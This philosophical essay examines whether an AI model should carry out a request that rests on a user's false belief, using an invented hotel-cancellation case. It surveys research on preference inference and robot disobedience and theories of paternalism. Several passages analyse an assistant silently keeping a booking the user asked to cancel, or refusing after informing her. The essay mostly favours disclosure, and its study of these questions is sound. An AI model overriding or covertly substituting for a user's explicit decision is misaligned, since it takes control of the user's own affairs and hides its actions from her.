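Someone may have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, while their informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that this preference doesn't justify telling the actual person to want vanilla unless vanilla serves an aim they already have. He thinks that appealing to a general desire for pleasure would be circular, because the theory is meant to explain what pleasure and well-being are. Even if the person has a suitable aim, they may be unable to check what the informed self tells them. If the informed self says that mangoes give exactly the delight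 that the person gets from a favorite ice cream, nobody can compare the two experiences.

Shemmer thinks these restrictions have an awkward result. He imagines wanting to see the latest Bond film and having a terrible time at it, although it is a good action film. While watching it, he finds that he wants something subtler. Most people would say a drama would have been better for him. But nothing he could have learned beforehand would have made it irrational to want the Bond film, so on the last reading his informed self could not have recommended the drama. Shemmer concludes that people must give up either the theory or their intuitions about such cases.

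Sobel is less strict about taste. He thinks that if he would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, that is enough to connect it to him in the right way, and he notes that people ask locals with similar tastes where to eat. This seems right for most requests about food or films, since people who ask for a restaurant usually want to enjoy their dinner, and a helper can point to that aim without defining pleasure.

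The first two readings also become much less troubling when Ana's informed self knows only one more thing than she does. The announcement would explain her change of mind, and knowing where the conference is wouldn't make her all-knowing.

Shemmer's account ends up relying only on a person's existing aims and on facts that someone could in principle check. These limits are sensible for a helper, though Shemmer regards them as a weakness in a theory of well-being. The assistant can keep the room because Ana wanted to attend the conference and anyone can look up where it is. If it kept the room because it was convinced she would fall in love with Lisbon, it could not point to any aim of hers or any fact she could check.

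### A single fact that changes a person

Learning some facts would change a person far more than learning where a conference is held. In another invented example, Tomas asks his assistant to order a plaque for his father, "who died defending our village". The assistant has searched the town's records for him and knows that Tomas's father betrayed several neighbors to the enemy. Tomas became a soldier because of the story about his father and has raised his children on it.

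Correcting this one false belief might also change Tomas's trust in the mother who told him the story, his pride in his career and his idea of what loyalty requires. He might then want no plaque at all, one for the neighbors, or the same plaque without the inscription, because he loved his father anyway. Rosati's objection regains most of its force, since the informed Tomas could be so different that the actual Tomas might reject him as a spokesman.

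It is also unclear when to consult the informed Tomas. An hour after hearing the truth, he might want nothing more to do with his father's memory, and five years later he might have forgiven his father. Shemmer notes that even a fully informed self would keep having new experiences, which could change its desires. Minimal correction doesn't specify how long the person has known the truth. Ana would probably give the same answer after a minute as after a month.

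A defender of informed desires could reply that Tomas still has aims that the truth wouldn't change, such as being honest with his children, and that these narrow down what he would want. They may rule out the original inscription, but they don't determine which of the remaining options he would choose. Shemmer describes an informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and Tomas's response to the records would be similar. The assistant can infer what Ana would do from her goal, but it has no comparable way to infer what Tomas would do, so it shouldn't order a different plaque in his name.

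## Whether a helper can know what the informed person would want

There may be no definite answer to what Tomas would want if he were informed. There probably is one for Ana, but her assistant has to infer it from a short message that people who want quite different things could have written.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a simple example of the problem of *underdetermination*. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a store shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. What people do depends on both what they want and what they believe, so an observer who sees only Ben's choice can't tell which explanation is right.

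At least three versions of Ana could have written "Cancel my Lisbon hotel, the conference has moved online":

| What Ana wants | What she believes | What she would want if she knew the truth |
|---|---|---|
| To attend | The conference has moved | Keep the room |
| To stay at home | The conference has moved | Cancel |
| To stay at home | The conference is still in Lisbon, but she wants a polite excuse | Cancel, since she already knows |

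Suppose that before Ana's message arrived, the assistant thought there was a 90% chance she wanted to attend the conference. If believing it had moved would certainly make her cancel, whether or not she had wanted to go, her request gives the assistant no reason to change that estimate.

But her mistake might give it one. Someone looking forward to a trip may check an announcement that seems to call it off, while someone who dreads the trip may be happy to believe the announcement. Suppose Ana had a 2% chance of misreading the announcement if she was eager to go and a 10% chance if she was reluctant. Leaving aside the polite excuse, the probability that she wants to attend is now 0.9 × 0.02 ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 64%.

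Other evidence can raise the probability again. If Ana also asks the assistant to sign her up for the online sessions, and an eager Ana is five times as likely to ask for that as a reluctant one, it goes back up to 90%. De Font-Reaulx makes a similar point about Ben. If we already know that he hates anchovies, he probably picked up the wrong can.

Suppose Ana loses 4 points if she is left with an unwanted room and 10 if the assistant wrongly cancels it. Keeping the room is then the better guess whether the chance that she would want it is 64% or 90%. But the expected loss from keeping it without asking is about 1.4 points at 64% and 0.4 at 90%, so an assistant that ignores what the mistake suggests about Ana will underestimate this loss and ask her too rarely.

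### What choices alone can show

Economists and AI researchers both try to infer people's preferences from large records of their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods of both fields. These methods assume that people choose whatever they expect to reward them most over time. A person's behavior then depends on how rewarding they find each outcome, what they believe each action will lead to, and how much they care about the future. Researchers observe the behavior and try to infer these three things from it.

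Rawat and Rust explain that this is impossible without further assumptions, because there are more unknowns than observations. If a person can be in |*S*| situations and has |*A*| possible actions in each, their behavior supplies |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) numbers. Rawat and Rust count 1 + |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) + |*S*|²|*A*| unknowns in the explanation. With only two situations and two actions, researchers must find 11 unknowns from 2 numbers. Watching the person for longer makes the 2 numbers more precise but doesn't add any.

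Economists often fill the gap by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen are accurate. This may be reasonable for choices people make repeatedly, but it rules out Ana's mistake. An assistant that assumed she knew where the conference was would conclude from her message that she didn't want to go.

Researchers can instead assume they know what someone wants and infer what that person believes. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game. With some further restrictions, the direction of each serve then reveals what the server believes about the chances of winning. Similarly, a helper can safely assume that someone about to drink a glass of petrol doesn't want to drink petrol. Ana's assistant can't be as sure that she wants to spend a week at a conference.

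A model that fits someone's past behavior perfectly may still fail once circumstances change. Rawat and Rust point out that researchers can always build such a model by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Ana's informed want is what she would want if one of her beliefs changed, so an assistant's good record of predicting her requests doesn't show that it can identify that want.

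### Early models of people who make mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer preferences, false beliefs and biases together. They described a possible person, *θ*, by what the person likes, what they believe, how they respond to temptation and how randomly they choose. Their program considers many such people and works out how likely each would be to act as the observed person did. It then combines this with how plausible each was to begin with:

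*P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)*

A helper who infers what a person wants from what they did gets a range of explanations with a probability for each. In one example, somebody takes a long route through a small town, passes a closed noodle shop, and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. They may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or they may have wanted the cafe all along and gone the long way to avoid a tempting donut store. The route is good evidence that they like noodles if they believed the noodle shop was open, but otherwise it is no evidence either way.

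Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route in their own words, and another 31 to explain a walk that ended at a donut store. In both cases, people's most common explanations fell into the three categories that the program ranked highest. Another 50 people saw someone choose the donut store twice and the cafe once, and 54% of them concluded that the person preferred the cafe. The program gave that conclusion a probability of 59%.

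These experiments suggest that the program interprets behavior somewhat as people do. They can't show that the program or the people are right, because the walker was imaginary and had no real preferences to check the answers against. The judges' near-even split also shows that three choices may reveal little about what someone prefers. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences, and they call for a better standard than human judgment.

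In 2017, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, asked when a robot should act on such inferences. In their model, a human repeatedly gives orders, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks the human would prefer. They assume that:

- The robot and the human have the same goal.
- The human knows what she wants, and the robot has to learn it from her orders.
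- The human sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve her well.

The person makes mistakes at random, but serious ones less often than slight ones. The probability that she gives an order is proportional to exp(*Q*/*β*), where *Q* is how good the order is for her and *β* is how erratic she is.

Milli and colleagues define the *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward a robot can expect to gain for a human by using its own judgment instead of obeying. They prove that this advantage is never negative for the best possible robot, and that such a robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. In their simulations, a robot that kept learning about the human became less obedient, until it followed her orders only when they were the best available.

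These results depend on the robot having a correct list of the things she might care about. When the researchers left some out, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant things, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period of, for example, ten orders. The robot obeys them all and checks whether, judging by each order alone, it would have chosen to obey. If it often wouldn't have, its list is probably incomplete and it should continue to obey. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

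Ana's mistake is different because it isn't random. Suppose a person who wants a room has a 10% chance of asking to cancel it by accident. The chance of her doing so three times in a row is one in a thousand, so a robot that hears the request three times can reasonably conclude that she doesn't want the room. But Ana will repeat her request as long as she thinks the conference has moved, however often the assistant reads it back. A robot that treats false beliefs as random slips therefore becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion each time she repeats herself. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't err at random, and they cite Evans and colleagues as a step toward a better model. The robot they study can't ask questions or tell the human anything, so their results don't count against disclosure.

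In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) consider requests that rest on a user's false beliefs. In their example, a user asks a robot for tea and suggests that it fetch a ladder, climb it and take the good tea leaves from the cupboard. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. If the robot ignores this plan, it will make tea from some poor leaves within reach.

The robot instead works out what would happen if the user's beliefs were true. The user would get tea made with good leaves, and the robot would have used a ladder. What the user really wants must include the tea and may include anything else in that expected outcome:

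*Gₕ ⊆ G\* ⊆ T(πₕ, Iₕ, Dₕ)*

Here *Gₕ* is what the user asked for and *G\** is what the user really wants. The last term is the outcome the user expects from the plan *πₕ*, given their beliefs about the starting situation (*Iₕ*) and about what the robot can do (*Dₕ*).

If the robot can't produce the whole expected outcome, it asks about particular parts of it. Mechergui and Sreedharan think a general question such as "Is that all you want?" would fail, because the user wouldn't think to mention, for instance, that the tea should contain water. The robot asks the most informative questions first and stops when it finds a plan that is sure to satisfy the user or determines that none exists.

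They tested this on 25 standard planning problems with simulated users. In 13 of them, the robot didn't need to ask anything, because it could produce everything the user expected. In the others it often asked many questions, averaging 29.3 out of a possible 55 on one problem and 6.4 out of 7 on another. The cup of tea took 4.2 questions on average.

This method suits Ana's case quite well. She expects to stay at home, avoid paying for a room and attend the conference online. If there is no online version, she can't have all three, and the assistant has to find out which ones matter to her. If it asked the obvious question, "Would you mind missing the conference?", she would immediately ask why she was going to miss it, so it is hard to find out what she wants without also telling her the truth.

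The method's main weakness is that the robot must know what the user believes before it starts. Ana happened to give her reason, but if she had written only "Cancel my Lisbon hotel", the assistant would have had to guess her belief as well as her goal.

### Changing a belief and predicting what follows

More recent work has tried to infer beliefs from behavior and then change them. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places. All are open, but some pedestrians believe that certain places are closed. The researchers trained a program to estimate each pedestrian's desires from past trips, and their beliefs from past and recent trips together. If someone stops visiting a favorite place, they may think it has closed.

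The program predicts where a pedestrian will go next using only these estimates and the path so far. The researchers can therefore change one belief, leave the desires alone and see how the prediction changes, which is essentially minimal correction. When they made a simulated pedestrian believe that a place was closed, the program predicted a lower chance that the pedestrian was heading there, although Doering and colleagues describe the effect as complex.

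The researchers could train the program this way because they knew what their simulated pedestrians believed and wanted. They point out that records of real people don't contain this information, and they don't claim that anyone could recover it from behavior alone. For example, a person who stops going to a favorite cafe may just have gotten tired of it.

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) added the question of when to step in. A robot watches people in a simulated home and should help only when a false belief or an unstated goal gets in someone's way. In one example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing while this makes no difference to him, but brings him the apple from the refrigerator once he can't find it.

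The AI models they tested did badly. GPT-5.4 stepped in at the right time in only about 11% of the cases where help was needed, and it completed about 4% of the tasks. The researchers' own system, MindClaw, keeps separate records of where things are and where each person thinks they are. It stepped in at the right time in roughly 36% of cases and completed 14% of the tasks, but it completed none when it ran without those records. Newer models may do better. Still, the apple is an easy case. The robot has to discover David's false belief, but it doesn't have to work out whether he wants the apple, since someone looking for an apple presumably wants one.

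An assistant that knows what someone believes may still not use this knowledge well. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) describes an experiment that gave language models the correct beliefs before they attempted 40 tasks. One model's successes rose from 22 to 30, but another's fell from 2 to 1, and Claude's fell from 38 to 37. Models could also choose correctly without fully understanding the beliefs involved. One made 145 correct choices, and its account of those beliefs contained at least one error every time. An assistant that correctly keeps Ana's room may likewise misunderstand her in ways that matter for her next request.

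### Using a person's reasons, or other people's choices

De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic, because he thinks people's values are connected in ways that make them predictable. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu. A program that records only that she likes being vaccinated has missed the point. If it also knows why she wants the shot, it can predict that she would see little value in it if she were already immune. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as:

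*V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)*

The first term is how much the person values *o* for itself. The second adds up the difference that the person thinks *o* makes to the other things they care about. Correcting a belief can change the second term but should not affect the first, so the assistant has to know whether Ana also values staying at home for itself.

A helper can sometimes easily tell what an informed person would want. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because nearly everyone values their health. For the same reason, a bartender can tell that a stranger wouldn't want petrol in his glass. Such predictions are less reliable when people's aims differ, as they do with conferences.

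A helper could also rely on what similar people want. De Font-Reaulx notes that Spotify can use other listeners' choices to predict which unfamiliar music someone will like, and that Earp and colleagues have applied prediction to the preferences of incapacitated patients. He doubts that such methods will work well when a choice depends on someone's personal circumstances, or when nobody has faced anything like it before. If 80% of people who book rooms for a conference would keep them after learning that it hadn't moved, that figure is a sensible starting point for predicting what Ana would want, but she could easily be among the other 20%.

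Accurately predicting what an informed person would want wouldn't settle what a helper should do with that prediction. De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of a person who smokes only because they falsely believe that smoking has a negligible effect on their health. He asks whether an AI should help them smoke or do what they would want if they knew better, and leaves the question open.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

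Some economists doubt that there is anything for a helper to predict. Their dispute is about the common practice of judging public policies by what people would choose if they didn't make mistakes. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes people's actual preferences from their informed and ideal preferences. Informed preferences are those people can form from accurate information and careful judgment, while ideal preferences correspond roughly to full idealization. Fumagalli gives up ideal preferences and defends informed ones, which are closer to minimal correction.

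Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that this approach imagines an "inner rational agent" inside each person, with consistent preferences that errors of reasoning hide. They see "no general reason" to believe in such agents. Fumagalli presents the objection as a dilemma for economists. If informed preferences are real attitudes, psychology gives us little reason to think that people have them. If they are only hypothetical, they face Rosati's worry that an informed self may have too little to do with the actual person.

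Fumagalli replies that economists can say what makes a preference informed without claiming that it already exists in the person's mind. For example, they can require that it be consistent and rest on accurate information. He thinks preferences that meet these conditions are still closely enough connected to people's welfare, because satisfying them tends to serve people's own goals better.

He illustrates this with Bernheim and Rangel's method. Under this method, option A is better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available. If the person's choices between them vary with something irrelevant, such as how someone presents the options, the method leaves open which is better, unless some of those choices are demonstrable mistakes. Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the person's understanding of the options conflicts with the information available to them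 and they would choose differently if they understood the options correctly.

Ana clearly meets the first half of this definition, because she could have read the correct announcement. The second half is harder to apply, because the assistant is still trying to find out whether she would choose differently. But it can look at what she did before she was mistaken. She booked the room when she knew that the conference was in Lisbon, and kept it until she misread the announcement. This is reasonable evidence that she would want to keep it, and it doesn't depend on any inner rational Ana. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because people's plans change after they book, and leaving a booking alone takes no effort.

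Sugden also argues that even if people had informed preferences, the idea that economists could reconstruct them is "a mirage". Rizzo and Whitman add that when someone's preferences conflict, there are usually several ways to resolve the conflict and no way to tell which is right. Fumagalli answers that people are rarely so inconsistent that economists can learn nothing. Many people revise inconsistent choices once they notice them. Economists can also use other evidence, including hypothetical choices, eye-tracking data and factual questions that test whether people understand their options. If the amount people will pay for something depends on how the question is worded, economists can report a range instead of a single figure. He concedes that this work depends partly on judgments about what welfare is.

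Like most objections to full idealization, these objections are much weaker against the claim that Ana wouldn't cancel if she knew where the conference was. But even Bernheim thinks people often weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose. If Ana has never seriously considered whether she wants to spend that week in Lisbon, she may have no answer until somebody asks her.

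Economists who study a new tax have to reconstruct people's preferences because they can't discuss the tax with everyone who will pay it. Ana's assistant can usually ask her. It could even use one of Fumagalli's sources of evidence and start with a factual question, such as "Where do you think the conference is?"

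## When acting on a corrected request is paternalistic

If the assistant keeps Ana's room without telling her, she may well call this paternalistic when she finds out, even if it guessed correctly what she would want. Whether she would be right depends partly on the definition of paternalism, and philosophers use different ones.

### Three definitions

Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, suggests that a helper acts paternalistically toward someone when three conditions hold:

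- What the helper does, or fails to do, interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy.
- The person hasn't consented to it.
- The helper does it only because they believe it will promote the person's welfare, interests or values.

Silent substitution seems to meet all three conditions. The assistant has kept Ana's decision about her own booking from taking effect. She hasn't agreed to this, and it doesn't matter that she hasn't objected, because, as Dworkin points out, people may be unaware of what someone is doing to them. The assistant also did it for her sake.

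Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to pin down. He counts lying as interference, along with withholding information that a person has a right to. But he leaves open whether a wife interferes with her husband's liberty if she hides her own sleeping pills because he may be suicidal.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects the third condition. As Groll (2012) reports in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, she thinks it can be enough that the helper puts their own judgment or agency in place of the person's, claiming to know or do better in a matter the person has the authority to handle herself. Suppose a travel agent keeps Ana's room because he can't bear to watch a client mishandle a booking, and gives no thought to her welfare. His behavior is paternalistic by Shiffrin's definition but not by Dworkin's.

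Groll thinks that most definitions put too much weight on whether the helper acts against the person's will. In one of his examples, Ernest is deep in debt and hopes his friend Sabina will pay it off, but he hasn't gotten around to asking. Sabina pays it without considering whether he would want her to. She happens to do what he wants, but her attitude toward him still seems paternalistic.

In another example, a patient called Bob understands his condition and refuses surgery. His doctor weighs his refusal against everything else that affects his welfare, concludes that getting his way would be best for him, and tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob could fairly reply that it wasn't her decision to make. Groll says the doctor treats Bob's will as *substantially decisive*, meaning it is the weightiest consideration in her judgment of what is good for him.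 She should have treated it as *structurally decisive*, like an order that makes her opinion about what is good for him irrelevant. By Groll's definition, a helper acts paternalistically when they act for someone's good without treating that person's will as structurally decisive.

An assistant that cancels Ana's hotel can therefore be paternalistic too, if it cancels because it concluded that she would be happier getting her way. An assistant that keeps the room has at least considered what Ana would want, which Sabina did not do for Ernest, but it is acting on its own prediction rather than on a decision Ana has made.

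Groll doesn't think paternalism is always wrong. Someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't make them acts paternalistically but does nothing disrespectful. Groll suggests that paternalism toward people who can decide for themselves is wrong if the helper acts partly from a belief that those people are likely to use their judgment badly. He imagines two employers who ban trans fats from their company cafeterias for their employees' good. Eleanor imposes the ban although all her employees oppose it, while Zella does so after her employees ask for it and persuade her. Only Eleanor distrusts her employees' judgment, and Groll thinks only she acts wrongly.

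The result of this test may depend on whether Ana was at fault for her mistake, which is odd because the booking is hers either way. She misread an announcement that she could have read correctly, so an assistant that overrides her partly because she was careless fails the test. If the organizers had instead published a false announcement and she had read it correctly, the assistant would have no complaint about her judgment, and it isn't clear that it would fail the test by keeping the room without telling her. Groll also considers a simpler test, on which it is wrong to override people in matters where they have authority. He is unsure whether his own test should replace the simpler one or supplement it, but Ana's case is a reason to keep both.

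### The man on the bridge

The best-known case for acting on a corrected want comes from *On Liberty* (1859), in a passage that The Ethics of Suicide's *John Stuart Mill* reprints. A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is "no time to warn him of his danger". Mill thinks that an official, or anyone else, may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river.

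Mill lets the passer-by seize the man, who steps onto the bridge only because of a false belief and would want to be stopped if he knew the truth. But he allows this only because a warning is impossible, and he assumes that the bridge is certain to be unsafe. The example therefore doesn't support silent substitution when the person can be told. If there is only a danger of harm, Mill thinks only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk. Other people should then warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

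Mill argues similarly about poisons. He argues that the law may require sellers to label them because no buyer could wish to be unaware that they are poisonous. But he opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poisons always expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain for legitimate uses.

The man on the bridge also finds out that somebody has stopped him, so he can ask why and the passer-by can tell him. Silent substitution is more like a passer-by switching the signposts so that the man takes another route without learning anything. The man would still believe that the first bridge was safe and might use it the next day, even though Mill's remark about what the man desires might seem to justify the switch as well.

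In Dworkin's retelling, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows the bridge is damaged. If he does know and wants to cross anyway, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist has to let him. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then.

This version is closer to the assistant's position than Mill's is, because the assistant doesn't know whether Ana would still want to cancel. It justifies waiting to cancel until she knows where the conference is. Even if the assistant has to act before it can reach her, as the passer-by does, it can tell her afterward what it did.

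Mill may not have been a consistent soft paternalist. For instance, he denied that the law should enforce a contract by which a person sells himself into slavery, and he didn't limit this to people who misunderstood the contract. Szerletics points out in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity* that Mill never used the term "soft paternalism" and that his views have to be pieced together from scattered passages.

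### Choices that are voluntary enough

The distinction between soft and hard paternalism comes from Joel Feinberg. In an early statement that Szerletics quotes, Feinberg said the state may protect people from harming themselves when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it must intervene temporarily to find out whether the conduct is voluntary.

Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, lists what makes a choice less voluntary in Feinberg's view:

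- coercion or duress
- a mistake about a fact that matters to the decision
- an emotional state that prevents clear thinking
- errors of reasoning
- a lack of careful thought

Few choices would be perfectly voluntary by this standard, so Feinberg requires only that they be voluntary *enough*. A choice must be more voluntary when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo.

A gross mistake about a relevant fact makes a choice substantially nonvoluntary. In Arneson's example, a person reaches for a white poison, mistaking it for table salt, and anyone may stop them. Arneson adds that a false belief can sustain a basic desire, and that Feinberg's position would then allow others to restrict the person "until the false factual belief can be corrected". This restriction is temporary, like the passer-by's grip on the man at the bridge.

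Ana's mistake is gross in this sense, because it concerns the only reason she gave. Smaller mistakes may not matter. If a diner orders the fish because he wrongly thinks it was caught that morning, his choice is probably voluntary enough. The waiter should bring it, though he might mention that it came in yesterday.

Feinberg was writing about what the state may punish, and Arneson can't find that he took a position on how private individuals should treat each other. Applying Feinberg's test to an assistant therefore extends his view. The extension is fairly natural, because an assistant can tell an individual a relevant fact, whereas a criminal law has to treat everyone who does a certain thing in roughly the same way.

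Arneson objects that Feinberg defends only "personal sovereignty lite". If a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", as Feinberg says, Arneson finds it strange that he loses authority over it by being mistaken. Nobody thinks a country is entitled to invade its neighbor because the neighbor bases its policies on demonstrably false theories. A truly sovereign person could likewise mismanage his life without giving others the right to intervene.

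Arneson points out that voluntary choices can be disastrous too. An unlucky person could make careful, well-informed decisions for years and have every one turn out badly. If we stop mistaken people because they are about to hurt themselves, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also stop people who are about to hurt themselves through a choice that is just voluntary enough. Szerletics adds that nobody can objectively determine how voluntary is enough.

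A soft paternalist can reply using Arneson's comparison with countries. Sending troops across the border would violate a country's sovereignty, but sending its government a report showing that its figures are wrong would not. Telling Ana about the conference and waiting for her answer is like sending the report. The exact threshold of voluntariness matters much less here than it does for someone who wants to override a request without telling the person, because a short wait does Ana little harm, however voluntary her request was.

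Arneson's argument about fairness is harder to answer. Some people, through no fault of their own, are much worse than others at making decisions, and they tend to end up worse off. He calls antipaternalism "an ideology of the good choosers" because sensible paternalistic laws would mainly benefit bad choosers. Disclosure also favors good choosers, since a fact is most useful to people who know what to do with it. If a borrower is told that a loan will cost him 40% a year, understands this and takes the loan anyway, a soft paternalist has to let him, while Arneson might support a law against such loans.

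That may be a good reason for the law, but it is a weaker reason for letting each helper decide which clients choose badly, because the helper may misjudge them or have something to gain. Arneson concludes only that hard paternalism can be acceptable and sometimes required, not that it is generally a good policy.

### People who are to blame for their own ignorance

Jason Hanna questions whether a person's ignorance should make any difference to whether others may intervene. Most opponents of paternalism think that autonomy protects a competent person's informed choices about their own life, but not their ill-informed ones. Hanna argues that when people are responsible for their own ignorance, this exception permits either more intervention than its supporters want or less.

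It is hard to say when others may intervene if a person's ignorance is his own fault. Suppose a climber refuses to look at the weather forecast, and a storm is coming. If ignorance always permits intervention, other people may hold him back, but they may also stop anyone from buying an old car without having a mechanic inspect it. If ignorance permits intervention only when it isn't the person's fault, and the man at the unsafe bridge missed a warning sign because he was looking at his phone, the passer-by has to let him fall.

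A defender of the exception can reply that these two people are ignorant in different ways. The climber knows there may be a storm and has decided to climb without finding out. He has accepted the risk of being wrong, so his decision doesn't rest on a belief that the weather will be good. The man with the phone hasn't accepted any risk, because it never occurred to him that the bridge might be unsafe. Ana is like him, because although she was careless, she didn't knowingly take the risk that she had misread the announcement.

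This reply works less well for someone who half suspects the truth and avoids checking. But classifying that person matters less if the helper only intends to tell them the truth. Briefly telling the climber about the storm is a small intrusion, unless he prefers not knowing for its own sake, and he can still set off afterward.

Hanna also distinguishes between voluntarily bringing something about and voluntarily taking a risk of it. This distinction causes trouble for Mill's explanation of the bridge case, which is that the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. Suppose a second man knows that the bridge gives way under one person in ten and crosses anyway because he is late for work. He doesn't desire to fall either. If not desiring to fall makes it permissible to stop the first man, it should also make it permissible to stop the second.

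Hanna concludes that a person's ignorance is irrelevant to whether we may intervene in their choice. If we may intervene in an ill-informed choice, we may also intervene in an otherwise similar informed one, at least if the intervention would do about as much good. So he thinks we should sometimes accept openly paternalistic reasons for intervening.

This is a good objection to Mill's wording, but a soft paternalist can explain the difference another way. The second man has decided that getting to work on time is worth a one-in-ten chance of falling. The first hasn't made any decision about the danger, so stopping him long enough to warn him doesn't overrule any choice of his.

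Hanna's condition that the benefits be similar also excludes many ordinary requests. In the earlier hotel example, keeping the room was worth 9.72 points to Ana if she wanted to attend the conference, but −3.02 if she dreaded the trip. If Ana knows where the conference is and still asks to cancel, she probably dreads the trip, so keeping her room would harm her. Hanna's argument is strongest when an intervention would save a life, because the benefits are most alike in those cases.

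### Correcting only the means

The assistant could defend itself by saying that it hasn't imposed any aims on Ana. In Dworkin's terms, a *weak* paternalist thinks others may interfere with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. A *strong* paternalist would also interfere with the ends. If a man is about to jump out of a window because he thinks he will float gently down, both would restrain him. If he is jumping because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, a weak paternalist would not restrain him.

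By this standard, the assistant has corrected only Ana's means. Arneson goes further and says that restricting people to serve their own present view of their good isn't paternalism. He thinks many commentators, including Feinberg, agree.

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe argues that acting on a corrected request is still paternalistic, though easier to justify. Paternalism is *external* when the helper judges the person by someone else's values, as when a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because most of society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken. It is *internal* when the helper appeals to what the person would value under suitable conditions, such as having a fuller imagination or more coherent views.

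Internal paternalism covers some requests very different from Ana's. Ben-Moshe describes Mr. R., a rider who is paralyzed in a fall and can't breathe without a ventilator. His doctors have explained his condition, his mind is clear, and he asks them to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse because the trauma has left Mr. R. unable to think in terms of the values he has long lived by.

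The intern may be right about Mr. R.'s values, but she can't point to any fact about his condition that he has overlooked. She prefers his earlier judgment to his present one. In Ana's case, the assistant can say exactly what she has gotten wrong and where she could look it up. A helper who claims to be correcting only how someone pursues a goal should be able to do the same.

Still, being right about the means doesn't give the assistant the authority to choose them. A person who asks for a taxi to the station wants to get there, but it is normally up to them whether to take the bus instead. Shiffrin's definition covers this case, since it includes helpers who think they could better *implement* what someone else has the authority to do.

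### "She would have agreed"

The assistant might add that Ana would have agreed to what it did. This could be a prediction about her, and so evidence of what she wants, or it could be part of an argument for a general rule. Dworkin describes a contractualist view on which paternalism is justified when we would all agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motives. For example, people know they can become depressed, so they might all accept brief interventions to prevent suicide while someone finds out whether they are ill.

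Dworkin thinks we might accept Feinberg's rule, which lets other people step in to give us information or point out flaws in our reasoning but requires them to respect any voluntary choice we then make. That rule supports telling Ana. It is harder to see why she would accept a rule that let helpers change her plans without ever telling her, because she would have no way to check whether they were using it properly.

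The remark could also mean that imaginary agreement takes the place of real agreement, but this is the least convincing version. Dworkin's second condition is about consent a person has given, and Ana hasn't given any. On Groll's account, a person's will has authority because it works like an order, and Ana's only order was to cancel.

Ben-Moshe notes that Enoch, in writing about when hypothetical consent matters, discusses the role of alienation and of how central something is to a person's self. These ideas suggest that hypothetical consent should count for more when ignoring it would violate a deep commitment. If a Jehovah's Witness arrives at a hospital unconscious, the fact that she would refuse a transfusion seems to matter a great deal, although she has refused nothing that day. Ana's preference for keeping a hotel room is much less central to who she is, so the assistant gains little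 by appealing to her hypothetical consent.

Van Oosterum lists both Enoch and Groll among the philosophers who would exclude paternalistic reasons instead of weighing them. If they are right, the assistant can't defend itself by showing that the room would do Ana a lot of good. It could still argue that "she would have agreed" is a claim about her will, not her good. But if it can reach her, it can ask instead of guessing. If she would agree, asking gets her real consent, and if she wouldn't, the defense is false. The passer-by at the bridge has a much better excuse for guessing, because there is no time to get the man's answer before he falls into the river.

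### Four things the assistant could do

The table below applies the three definitions to Ana's request. In the first row, the assistant cancels simply because she asked, and in the others it acts for her good. In the last row, Ana still wants to cancel after hearing the truth, and the assistant refuses.

| What the assistant does | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Groll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies in silence | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic |
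| Substitutes in silence | Paternalistic | Paternalistic | Paternalistic |
| Pauses and tells her | Slightly paternalistic | Not paternalistic | Depends on what she has tacitly allowed |
| Refuses after telling her | Doubtful, if she can cancel the room herself | Paternalistic | Paternalistic |

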